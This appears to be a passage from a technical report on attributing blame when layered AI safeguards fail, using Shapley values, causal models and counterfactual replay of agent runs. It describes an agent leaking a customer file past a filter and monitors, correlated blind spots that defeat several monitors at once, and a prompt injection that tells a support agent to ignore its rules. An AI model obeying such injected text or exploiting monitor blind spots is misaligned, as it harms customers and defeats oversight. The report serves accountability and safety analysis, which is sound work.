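Without the filter, the monitor and the responder would get 1/2 each in both models. Suzy and Billy also get 1/2 each for the bottle, even though only Suzy's rock hit it. Changing the weights on sets of different sizes would not make their shares unequal. Any rule that depends only on v, treats symmetric contributors alike and assigns exactly the whole harm must split it equally here.

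One remedy is to hold D at its actual value of 0 while calculating v. The equation becomes H = F AND M, which gives shares of 1/2 to the filter, 1/2 to the monitor and 0 to the responder. These shares agree with the verdict on causes, but they depend on the same impossible case and also hide the need for a second repair.

### Putting the failures in order

Another remedy is to give up symmetry. Frye and colleagues developed asymmetric Shapley values to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, with the model's inputs as the players. If one input completely determines another, the two carry the same information, and under symmetry they must share the credit. Frye and colleagues wanted to be able to give it all to the input that came first in the causal chain, so they let the user put any weights on the orders, as long as the weights add up to 1. The result still satisfies efficiency,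 linearity and nullity.

The weights they call distal allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. The opposite choice, proximate weights, favours immediate causes. They tried the distal version on a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also used. Researchers are still looking for faster ways to compute these values, as in *Beyond Shapley* (2026).

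For the leak, suppose we allow only the three orders in which the monitor fails before the responder: F, M, R; M, F, R; and M, R, F. If we weight them equally, the filter gets 2/3, the monitor 1/3 and the responder 0, which fits the preemption account. However, the distal rule does not give us this order, because the monitor's failure did not cause the responder's defect and only kept it from affecting the outcome. An investigator has to conclude that one failure preempted the other before choosing the weights, so the resulting shares reflect that conclusion and can't be used to support it.

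It can also badly misassign blame. An investigator might also put F first because the message reached the filter before anything else. That leaves only the order F, M, R, in which the monitor's failure completes the harm. The monitor then gets all the blame for the leak and the filter gets none, although the filter's failure was the only but-for cause.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* that this is a general problem. Putting a factor first favours it, as intended, if the factors carry overlapping information, but if they matter only in combination, the later one gets the credit. In one of their examples, the outcome is the product of two independent random quantities with mean zero. Knowing only one of them doesn't change the expected outcome, so whichever comes second gets all the credit. In another,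 the outcome is (2X₁ + 2X₂)², and the second quantity gets three times as much credit as the first, although the two have identical roles.

The effect also appears in real data on violent crime rates in American communities, which Kelen and colleagues analyzed. The proportion of residents aged 12 to 29 explained 7.58% of the variation by itself, and the proportion of men who had never married explained 9.22%. Together they explained 22.70%, so whichever was added second was credited with more than 1.6 times what it explained alone.

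To fix this, they use models that add up a separate effect for each factor. With such a model, the two factors together explained 10.83%, and the second no longer gained from its position. In a large set of mobile-network data, switching to additive models made little difference to the total explained. They conclude that the asymmetric method "generally performs well" but can mislead when factors interact.

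Safeguards are close to the worst case for an additive model, which cannot represent harm that gets through only when independent layers fail together. In the product example, the model gives both factors zero. It therefore seems reasonable to impose an order only on failures within one layer, where either failure was enough to defeat the layer, and to leave the order of the layers open.

### Sharing the blame of a group

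*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide blame that depends on what people believed before the harm, whereas the numbers so far have described a harm after it happened. The paper starts with its own version of the fishermen example, in which 100 people fish a lake and overfishing by ten is enough to destroy the stock. Each correctly expects the others to overfish, so each is almost blameless individually.

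They first define a group's blame as the amount by which it could have reduced the probability of harm by coordinating, multiplied by (N − c)/N to account for the cost of coordinating, c. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply the same factor to individuals. Fishermen who could have agreed on fines for overfishing are very blameworthy as a group. If no two of them speak the same language, the cost of coordinating is so high that the group has almost no blame.

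Suppose that the filter fails with probability 0.1, and that the monitor's team and the responder's team have both neglected their parts, each knowing that the other has too. Neither team could have reduced the risk alone, so each has an individual blameworthiness of 0. If both had done their work perfectly, the probability of a leak would have been 0, so together they have a blameworthiness of 0.1. If coordinating would have cost a quarter of N, this falls to 0.075, and the Shapley value gives each team 0.0375, so neither is excused by the other's neglect.

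To justify the division, Friedenberg and Halpern keep efficiency and symmetry and add strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one scenario as in another, its own blame must be at least as high in the first. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions. For blame, strong monotonicity is easier to accept than linearity because it does not require blame for different harms to add up.

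Their worked example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill everyone agrees should pass. Five vote no, and it fails. Any n members could have applied social pressure at a cost of 100n, raising every member's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. The blame depends on what each member believed:

| Member | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no, thought each other member 60% likely to vote yes, could have switched at a cost of 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
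| Same, but could have switched at a cost of 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| As in the top row, but thought pressure would add only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| As in the top row, but thought the others only 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| As in the top row, but voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The member who doubted that pressure would work has more blame than the member in the top row, although the group as a whole has less. A member's own vote matters more when persuasion is weak. Even the member who voted yes has a little blame, because she could have pressed the others. A reviewer who objects to a risky action but doesn't try to convince the rest of the panel is in a similar position.

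Each row uses one member's beliefs and costs, so the members' figures do not add up to any single group total. Efficiency holds only within one set of beliefs. To divide a fixed amount, an inquiry has to choose one set of beliefs for everybody, presumably what a reasonable person in the members' position would have believed.

Some philosophers would reject efficiency. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not in measurable amounts from each one. Kelen and colleagues similarly consider the joint effect of interacting factors a property of the combination. This is a good objection to treating 2/3 as a fact about the filter. It is weaker when someone has to split a bill, because the shares must then add up to the total whether or not responsibility itself can be divided.

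### Rules that compete with the Shapley value

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider agents that make a series of decisions towards a shared goal. The amount to divide is the gap between how well the agents did and how well they could have done. For each group, they calculate how much of the gap it could have closed while the others behaved as they did. They then compare five rules:

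- Marginal contribution charges each agent with what it could have prevented alone, as the but-for test does.
- Max-efficient rationality hands out as much blame as possible without charging any group more than that group could have prevented.
- The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index work as above.
- Average participation, their own proposal, takes each group in turn, splits what it could have prevented equally among its members, and averages over all the groups. Agents who never make a difference are left out.

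Applied to this report's examples, the rules give very different results.

| Rule | Leak: F, M, R | Three layers, each | Two defects in one layer, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1, 0, 0 | 1 in total, split left open | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average participation | 1/3, 4/21, 4/21 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

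Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for dividing blame can combine efficiency, symmetry, performance monotonicity and giving no blame to agents who make no difference. Performance monotonicity means that an agent should not get more blame for behaving in a way that leads to a better result, if the others' behaviour stays the same.

The proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. Together they earn nothing if both choose 0, and 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2. Any other pair of choices earns 0.9. If both choose 0, they fall 2 short of the maximum. Either could have closed that gap by switching to 2, so by symmetry each gets half of the blame, or 1. If the first agent chooses 1 instead, the earnings rise to 0.9 and the gap shrinks to 1.1. But the second agent can no longer improve the result by switching, so the first agent's blame rises to the full 1.1, even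 though its choice increased the earnings.

One of their simulations shows why this matters for oversight. One agent steers through a grid with dangerous squares, and another can override it for a small penalty. The overseer plans its interventions using a model of how the first agent behaves, and does best when that model is accurate. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the overseer also received the least blame when its model was accurate, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index it did not. A company that based penalties on Shapley shares could therefore penalize an overseer less for misunderstanding the system it oversees.

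The alternatives also have problems. In another simulation, four agents all made the wrong choice, and the experimenters varied how many would have had to choose differently to prevent the harm. When one was enough, marginal contribution assigned more blame than there was harm. When two were needed, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. Average participation never assigned too much, but it assigned less and less as more agents had to change, while the Shapley value always assigned blame equal to the harm.

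Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider investigators who do not know exactly how the agents behave. They propose that uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame, and name this condition after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. Shapley values calculated from a best guess about behaviour typically blamed some agent too much, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Taking the lowest value consistent with the evidence avoids this but leaves some blame unassigned. They conclude that no single rule is best. The Shapley value is the natural choice for an inquiry that must account for the whole harm, but it is a poor basis for incentives.

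### Safeguards that might have failed anyway

The calculation for the leak assumes that a repaired safeguard would certainly have worked. Mu and Najib (2026) drop that assumption in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They define v(S) as the probability of harm if the agents in S act as they did and the other agents do their best to prevent it.

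In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If neither brakes, a crash is certain. If only the second brakes, the probability of a crash is 0.6, and if only the first brakes, it is 0.2. If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The first car's failure to brake therefore raises the probability by 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if the second car brakes and by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it doesn't. The first car's share is the average of these, 0.64, and the same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the probability of a crash would have been 0.12 even if both cars had braked. If both had braked and crashed anyway, neither would have any responsibility.

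The first car gets more because it had the better chance of stopping. The same happens in the leak with the failure rates used earlier, 1 in 100 for a working filter and 1 in 10 for each of the other safeguards. The filter's share rises from 0.667 to about 0.723, because breaking a more reliable filter removes more protection. The monitor and the responder get about 0.138 each, and 0.002 is unassigned.

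### Does the method blame large contributors too much?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin complain that methods based on actual causation and the Shapley value "disproportionately blame agents who contribute more to an outcome". They cite a 2020 critique of Shapley values by Kumar and others, but that critique is about measuring the importance of a model's inputs, not about blame. Their own case studies, on essay grading and diagnosing pneumonia, do not test whether people would find a Shapley division unfair.

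The leak gives the complaint little support. The filter gets four times the monitor's share, but it was the only safeguard whose repair would have been enough to prevent the leak. When several independent layers fail, the Shapley value seems to err in the other direction, giving each failure a small share even though each was decisive. The complaint is more convincing where an agent gets more blame for doing better, as in the proof by Triantafyllou and colleagues.

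The pneumonia study points to a different and more serious problem. The AI system referred uncertain X-rays to a human, played by a stronger model. Of the 158 errors, 73 would not have happened if the human had decided. In another 83, the system did not refer the case, but the human would have made the same mistake. In the remaining two, the system did refer the case, and the human would have got it wrong anyway.

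Consider one of the 83 cases, in which three things were wrong: the AI's diagnosis, the missing referral and the human's judgement, which nobody used. Averaged over the six orders in which these faults can be added, the AI's wrong diagnosis gets 1/2 of the blame, the missing referral gets 0, and the human, who never saw the X-ray, gets 1/2. The missing referral gets 0 because a referral prevents the error if only the AI is wrong and causes it if only the human is wrong, and these two effects cancel out.

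Here again, the Shapley value does not account for preemption, and this affects a small contributor, or arguably someone who did not contribute at all. If an investigator leaves out the human's unused judgement and assumes that the human would have been right, the AI's diagnosis and the missing referral each get 1/2 of the blame. This agrees with the rule Qi, Schölkopf and Jin prefer, under which the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism are responsible.

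## How the choice of variables and norms changes the answer

In the pneumonia study, leaving the human's unused judgement out of the calculation raised the missing referral's share of the blame from 0 to 1/2. The results for the leak depend just as much on which variables the investigator includes.

### Splitting and merging components

If the investigator treats the monitoring layer as a single component, the leak required two failures, and the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each. If the investigator lists the monitor and the responder separately, the layer's total falls to 1/3. The investigator could also split the monitor into a detector, which should notice that a file is leaving, and an alerting service, which should page the responder. If both were broken, the layer's total falls to 1/4.

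| What the investigator lists | Filter | Monitoring layer in total | Each broken part of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, monitoring layer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Filter, monitor, responder | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Filter, detector, alerting service, responder | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Agent's attempt, filter, monitor, responder | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The filter's failure completes the harm in every order except those in which it comes first. With n broken parts in the layer, the filter therefore gets n/(n + 1) of the blame and the layer gets 1/(n + 1), so a team that neglected three parts of its layer gets less of the blame than a team that neglected one.

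The degree of responsibility also changes. When the monitor counts as two broken parts, two other repairs are needed before the leak depends on the responder, so the responder's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The filter's degree stays at 1. The Halpern-Pearl verdicts change less. Under the 2015 version of the definition, the filter's failure is a cause in every row, and all the broken parts of the layer together are another cause.

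The facts limit how much an investigator can change the shares of blame by dividing a safeguard into several variables. If only the detector was broken, dividing the monitor changes nothing, because a working part gets no share. The investigator also may not count one defect twice under two names. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) requires that the values of different variables not be logically related. Its example is a model with one variable for Martha saying "hello" and another for her saying it loudly, which would allow the meaningless intervention of making her say it loudly without saying it. But this rule does not limit how many defects an investigator can count when they are real and separate, and a thorough inspection of a neglected layer will usually find more of them.

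One remedy is the Owen value, which uses only the orders that keep each layer's parts together. The filter then gets 1/2, and the parts of the other layer share the remaining 1/2, however many there are. The investigator still has to choose the groups. Suppose one supplier made both the filter and the monitor, and the investigator groups failures by supplier. Of the four orders that keep the filter and monitor together, the filter completes the harm in three and the monitor in one. The responder, who got 1/4 when failures were grouped by layer, now gets nothing.

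The last row of the table counts the agent's own attempt as a contributor. The attempt was as necessary for the leak as the filter's failure, so the two get equal shares. A network connection was also necessary, and counting it reduces the layer's total to 1/10. There is no obvious point at which to stop adding necessary conditions, and the equations don't determine one.

### A defect behind two safeguards

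Suppose the filter and the monitor both run on the same language model, which does not recognise customer records inside a compressed file. Let S be 1 if the model has this blind spot, so that F = S and M = S. Setting S to 0 repairs both safeguards and stops the leak, so the blind spot is a but-for cause. An investigator who leaves S out treats the two failures as unrelated and assigns 2/3 of the blame to the filter and 1/6 to the monitor.

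Adding S to the model does not settle its share, which depends on how the investigator works out the harm for each group of failures:

- If the investigator sets F, M and R directly, S never makes a difference and gets 0.
- If the investigator repairs everything outside the group and lets the rest follow from the equations, S and F get 5/12 each, and M and R get 1/12 each.
- If the investigator counts only defects with an origin of their own, the contributors are S and R. The blind spot alone is enough to let the file out, so S gets 1 and R gets 0.

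The third calculation fits best if the filter and the monitor had no other faults. But someone chose to run both on one model, and that person's share of the blame could range from none to all of it, depending on a convention that few readers of an incident report would notice.

The way an investigator describes a shared defect can also change the list of causes. Suppose a server crashed and took down both the monitor and the pager. If the server has its own variable, the causes under the 2015 version are the crash, the filter's failure and the pair {M, R}. If the investigator instead writes that the monitor's failure made the pager fail, so that R = M, then repairing the monitor repairs both, and the pager's failure is not part of any cause. Rosenberg and Glymour illustrate this structure with the obedient gang.

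Dung and Mai examined how often safeguards share a defect by comparing seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which they might fail. Two of the techniques, training on feedback from another AI and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, have the same six weaknesses. Training on human feedback has five of those six. A better combination is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations. In their table these share only one weakness, that a model may generalise from its safety training in dangerous ways, but six of the seven techniques have it. Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. It also leaves out monitoring, so it is little help in judging filters and alarms.

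AI models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using models from different developers does not guarantee independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

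Software engineers encountered the problem earlier, when Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 programs. Many of these also failed together. Diversity among the programs helped, but their failures were not close to independent.

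Even a rare shared defect can account for most joint failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability q that a common cause defeats two barriers from the probabilities q₁ and q₂ that they otherwise fail independently. The probability that both fail is then

q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂.

With the failure rates used earlier, the filter fails on 1 attempt in 100 and the monitoring layer on 19 in 100, so without a common cause 19 attempts in 10,000 get through. Suppose the shared model also has a blind spot that covers 1 attempt in 200. The total rises to about 69 in 10,000, and 50 of those come from the blind spot. More layers built on the same model would not stop these 50. *SAGE* (2026) proves that, in general, extra layers cannot guarantee a joint failure rate below the rate of the common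 cause.

By the same figures, if a leak happened, the probability that the blind spot was behind it is 50/69, or about 72%, even though the blind spot affects few attempts. When two safeguards fail on the same night, an investigator therefore has good reason to look for a third variable behind both failures. The next section describes experiments on AI agents that measure how much worse an analysis gets when it leaves out shared infrastructure.

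### Safeguards that nobody installed

A second filter would also have stopped the file, but the company never installed one. Let N be 1 if the second filter is missing:

H = F AND N AND (M OR R).

Setting N to 0 stops the leak, so the missing filter is a but-for cause. A missing third filter and the absence of a guard beside the network cable are also but-for causes. If the investigator lists ten such absences, the real filter's Shapley share falls from 2/3 to 7/78, or about 9%.

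*Structural equations and causation* (Hall, 2007) argued that theories of this kind fail because they do not distinguish a system's default state from departures from it. *Structural Equations and Causation* (Hitchcock, 2009) replied to the critique and gave counterexamples to Hall's alternative theory. Defaults nevertheless became part of the Halpern-Pearl approach. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) combined the definition of cause with a theory of defaults, and *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) developed the combination into a ranking.

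One way to add norms to a causal model is to rank worlds by how normal they are. A world is a complete assignment of values to the model's endogenous variables, and the ranking can leave some pairs of worlds incomparable. The test for causes then works as before, except that the imagined world in which the outcome does not happen, called a witness, must be at least as normal as the actual world.

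A world in which the broken filter worked is more normal than the actual one, so the filter's failure is still a cause. If companies like this one do not normally have a second filter, a world with one is less normal than the actual world, so the absence of a second filter is no longer a cause. This normality condition can also exclude the network connection, just as it excludes oxygen when a match starts a fire. It may also exclude the agent's attempt. A company that installs safeguards because it expects such attempts has reason to treat them as given, although a team studying the agent's training would not.

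Halpern and Hitchcock's 2011 paper works through a hospital example with numbers. Billy is ill, and one of the hospital's 100 doctors is assigned to treat him but forgets. Any of the other 99 could have done it. A lower rank means a more normal world:

- rank 0: no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him
- rank 1: one doctor is assigned and treats him
- rank 2: one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him (what happened)
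- rank 3: one doctor is assigned and a different one treats him

The witness for the assigned doctor's omission has rank 1, which is more normal than what happened, so that omission is a cause of Billy still being ill. The witnesses for the other 99 doctors' omissions have rank 3, which is less normal than what happened, so those omissions are not causes.

Philosophers disagree about omissions in general, and Halpern and Hitchcock show that different rankings produce each of the main positions. In their example, a neighbour does not water some flowers in hot weather, and the flowers die.

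| Position | Ranking | Is the neighbour's omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Beebee, Moore | Watering is less normal than not watering | No |
| Dowe, Hall | Watering is as normal as not watering, but cool weather is more normal than either | Yes, but a lesser one than the heat |
| Lewis, Schaffer | Watering and cool weather are about equally normal | Yes, and so is every other neighbour's |
| McGrath | Watering is normal if the neighbour was supposed to do it | Only in that case |

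McGrath's position works best for safeguards, because an inquiry cannot use a theory under which missing safeguards never cause harm, or one under which every missing safeguard does.

The second row uses the ranking in another way, to grade causes by how normal their most normal witness is. This favours the shared blind spot over the filter's own failure, because repairing the language model makes both the filter and the monitor work, whereas a filter that works despite the blind spot leaves the monitor broken.

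Grading also fits some experimental results. Knobe and Fraser told participants that a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an urgent message. Only the assistant was allowed to take pens. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3, averaging 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller, at 4.05 to 2.51. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, the assistant's rating rose to 3.53, even though the assistant did the same thing in both versions. One team's breach of the rules may likewise make another team's failure look less like a cause.

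### A safeguard switched off on purpose

Suppose a company tests how well an agent can hack. It switches off a classifier that normally blocks hacking, because the classifier would spoil the test, and the agent then breaks into another company's systems. The classifier would have stopped this, so switching it off was a but-for cause. Whether it remains a cause once we add the normality ranking depends on whether "on" or "off" is normal. This is a practical question, because OpenAI's July 2026 test also ran without some of the protections in its public products.

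Halpern and Hitchcock allow several kinds of norm, which conflict here. If we go by what usually happens in such tests, "off" is normal and the decision was not a cause, but if we go by the company's products, "on" is normal and it was. "On" is also normal under a norm of proper functioning, because a classifier is supposed to classify. A company policy that requires tests to run without the classifier makes "off" normal. If the policy only permits this, the decision still counts as a cause, because a world with the classifier on is then at least as normal as what happened.

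Frequency is a poor guide to what counts as normal, because a company could make any omission normal by repeating it. Jonathan Livengood similarly asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether people could escape responsibility by building a reputation for negligence. They suspect that the neighbour would be just as culpable if everyone knew he or she was unreliable, but that people would attribute some of the causation to the homeowner for choosing such a neighbour. The company's own policy is also a poor guide, because the company wrote it.

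The law provides norms that the company did not write alone, such as legislation, contracts and the standard of the reasonable person. A seat belt that breaks in a crash may count as a cause of death if it was weaker than the legal standard, but not if it met the standard and the forces were extreme. Norms can also come from a person's role. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls the tasks and duties of a role "role-responsibility" and says they should be clearly stated, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that an investigator must be able to identify a norm, whatever its source, before deciding what caused the harm, which rules out "don't cause problems" and "install whatever would have prevented the accident".

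But treating either "on" or "off" as the norm ignores why the company thought it safe to switch the classifier off. Presumably, it expected the isolated environment to contain the agent. The norm is then "off only if the environment is sealed", which the ranking can represent because it applies to whole worlds. A world with the classifier off and the environment sealed is normal, and so is one with the classifier on and the environment unsealed. The actual world, with the classifier off and the environment unsealed, is less normal than either. Both witnesses are therefore normal enough to count, so the decision to switch the classifier off and the flaw in the environment are both causes. This seems a better answer than treating "on" or "off" by itself as normal, but it requires evidence that the company relied on the isolation when it made the decision.

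Critics object that such rankings make causation subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations remain objective once the variables are chosen, and that norms belong in actual causation because it is a specialised notion used to attribute responsibility after the event. They add that a lawyer would have to give reasons for a choice of norms. In their 2011 paper, they concede that the ranking gives the modeller a great deal of freedom, since one can reject any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness for it. If a safeguard was switched off on purpose, the company and its critics may agree on every equation but disagree about the cause because they apply different norms.

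### Whether verdicts settle down

Adding the variable D, which represents whether the responder actually approved the action, removed the responder's defect from the causes of the leak. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that adding variables can keep changing what counts as a cause, however detailed the model becomes.

The result concerns conservative extensions, which add variables without contradicting the old model. One model is a conservative extension of another if it only adds variables and each old variable has the same value in both models for every setting of the other old variables. The model with D is a conservative extension of the model without it, because the leak still happens for the same combinations of F, M and R.

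The verdict on the coffee machine that was broken on the night of the leak can change back and forth as variables are added. The machine had nothing to do with the leak, and a model containing only those two variables does not count it as a cause. Suppose we add a variable for the office ventilation, which was running. If the machine had worked while the ventilation was off, steam would have set off the fire alarm, which would have cut the network and kept the file inside. Because the ventilation was on, adding it doesn't change how the original variables behave. But under the contingency that it was off, the file leaks only if the machine is broken. The broken machine is therefore now a cause of the leak on the 2005 version, and part of a cause, together with the ventilation, on the 2015 version.

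Adding another variable can reverse this verdict, and adding one more can restore it. Halpern proves that under the 2005 version, the answer can alternate between yes and no indefinitely as variables are added, even though each model is a conservative extension of the one before. He calls this "somewhat disconcerting" but doesn't consider it a problem in practice. The new variables matter only when they take abnormal values, and if they mattered more often, we would probably have noticed them already.

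The ranking makes this reply precise. Suppose that a world is less normal than the actual one whenever a new variable takes a value other than its actual one. Then adding such variables, however many, cannot turn a single event that was not a cause into a cause. A combination of events can still become a cause, but it cannot stop being a cause and then become one again.

This protection applies only to findings that something was not a cause. More detail can still overturn a finding that something was a cause, as it did for the responder under the 2005 version.

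The assumption is also strong, as Halpern acknowledges, and it fails in the very cases that inquiries examine. Suppose the investigator takes the dead pager for granted and gives it no variable. The leak then depends only on the filter, H = F, so the monitor's failure is not a cause and its supplier escapes blame. If the investigator adds R for the pager, the monitor's failure becomes a cause on the 2005 version and part of one on the 2015 version. Halpern's result does not prevent this change, because a dead pager is not normal.

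### Conclusions that survive a change of model

Investigators can respond by trying several reasonable models and reporting the conclusions that hold in every one. Halpern and Hitchcock's 2011 paper supports a version of this idea. They say that if a verdict stops changing as a modeller adds variables, that is a strong reason to accept the model as sufficient, but if the verdict keeps changing, a lawyer should be able to challenge the model.

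The reply works well for statements about what would happen under interventions on the old variables. Halpern proves that these have the same truth value in every conservative extension. Two examples are "repairing the filter would have prevented the leak" and "repairing the monitor alone would not have prevented the leak, but repairing the monitor and switching on the pager would". Both keep their truth values when D, the shared blind spot and the ventilation are added. But-for causes and minimal repairs are therefore more stable than the labels "cause" and "part of a cause" when variables are added.

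It works badly for shares. The filter's share has been 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 5/12 and 7/78, and it was zero when only the blind spot and the responder counted. An investigator who has to divide a bill should settle the list of contributors before calculating anything, preferably with the agreement of those who will pay.

Someone also has to decide which models are reasonable. We can adapt Hall's example of a bad one to two offices, each with a broken filter and its own leak. Suppose we replace the variable for the first office's filter with one for whether the two filters are in the same state. The first office now has a leak if the filters match and the second office's filter is broken, or if they differ and the second office's filter works. If we hold the match fixed and repair the second office's filter, the first office's leak stops. In this model, the second filter's failure is therefore a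 cause of the first office's leak, even though the two have no connection.

Hall calls such a result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that the recoded model suits a different story, in which an interviewer learns only that two voters have the same preference and a tabulator works out one vote from the other. For the two offices, the objection to the model is that nobody can repair one filter and keep the pair matching without also repairing the other. A rule that every variable must stand for something that could change separately would exclude this model but not the ventilation.

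Philosophers have not agreed on a complete set of requirements for a suitable causal model. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* proposes a new principle, partly because those who think causation is objective have reason to resist adding norms to it. If an inquiry admits too many models, few verdicts about causes will hold in all of them, but if it admits too few, the verdicts may only reflect what the modellers left out.

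Even the durable conclusions hold only if the original model's equations are correct. If the agent would have uploaded the file to a public website after a working filter blocked the email, repairing the filter would not have prevented the leak. Adding that route corrects the original model rather than extending it, so Halpern's guarantee does not apply. Testing many models that all omit the upload route would make the filter's failure look like a very secure but-for cause.

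## Testing attribution by rerunning AI agents

Investigators can test whether the agent would still have uploaded the file if a working filter had blocked its email. If they kept a full record of the run, they can restore the agent and its computer to the moment before the email, fix the filter, and let the agent continue. This method is called counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a recorded episode with one element changed to see whether the outcome changes.

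Unlike a collapsed bridge, an AI agent can be run again with one safeguard changed, which gives unusually direct evidence about what would have happened. But agents choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may behave differently on a second run even if nothing has changed.

### Redrawing one decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but it only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier. Shah's method tries to find that earlier step by experiment.

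It treats the run as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent's instructions and the history so far determine how likely each possible action is. The agent samples one action, and a tool returns a result. An investigator can intervene by resampling the action from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing the tool's result, editing the history, or switching to a different model from that step on. Replacing a tool's result could simulate a working filter, but Shah bases attribution on resampling.

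To measure a step's effect, the investigator keeps all the earlier steps fixed, resamples that step and lets the agent continue to the end. After many repetitions, the investigator compares how often harm occurred in the reruns with the recorded outcome. If harm is much rarer in the reruns, the agent could easily have acted differently at that step.

However, each rerun also redraws every step after the one being tested. Suppose an agent first chooses a greeting and then sends out the customer file with probability 1/2, and that it sent the file on the recorded run. Redrawing the decision to send prevents the leak in half of the reruns, but so does redrawing the greeting, because the agent then decides again whether to send the file. The greeting therefore matters as much as the decision if steps are judged by the size of their effect.

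Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing anything after the decision leaves the leak in place, so the rule correctly picks the decision. The result can depend on the number of reruns, though, because a late step with a small effect might go undetected in 20 reruns and become the point of commitment in 2,000.

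A rule that picks one step cannot describe a failure that needed two. For these cases Shah uses the Shapley value, with the agent's steps as the contributors. Here v(S) is the probability of harm when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the rest. Suppose that harm requires two steps to go wrong, and that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn:

- with neither step kept, the probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
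- with one step kept, it is 0.3
- with both kept, it is 1

Keeping a step's mistake adds 0.21 to the probability of harm if the other step is redrawn, and 0.7 if the other mistake is kept too. Each step's share is the average, 0.455. Shah tested the method on a synthetic model with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they summed to 0.909, compared with the exact value of 0.91. The sum is below 1 because harm would still occur 9 times in 100 if the agent made every decision again.

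Redrawing one step at a time overcounts in this model. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, and together these changes lower the probability of harm by 0.91. Redrawing the second step alone lowers it by 0.7, so the two reductions add up to 1.61.

With more steps, there are too many orders to try them all, so Shah samples orders at random and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise. When the same set of steps recurs, the method estimates its probability of harm again, because reusing the earlier estimate would make the shares look more certain than they are. The synthetic test confirms the arithmetic on a case with a known answer, but it used three steps and no language model. Shah's demonstrations on agents use simulated tools and exclude real tools with side effects, because repeating a refund, for example, would cost real money.

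### Replacing a decision with a better one

If an agent makes the same mistake every time, each redraw returns the same action, and the step's measured effect is zero no matter how much harm it did. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement". Many safeguards repeat their mistakes in this way. For example, a filter that does not recognise customer records inside a compressed file will miss them on every rerun. To measure the effect of that failure, the investigator has to replace the filter's behaviour with correct behaviour.

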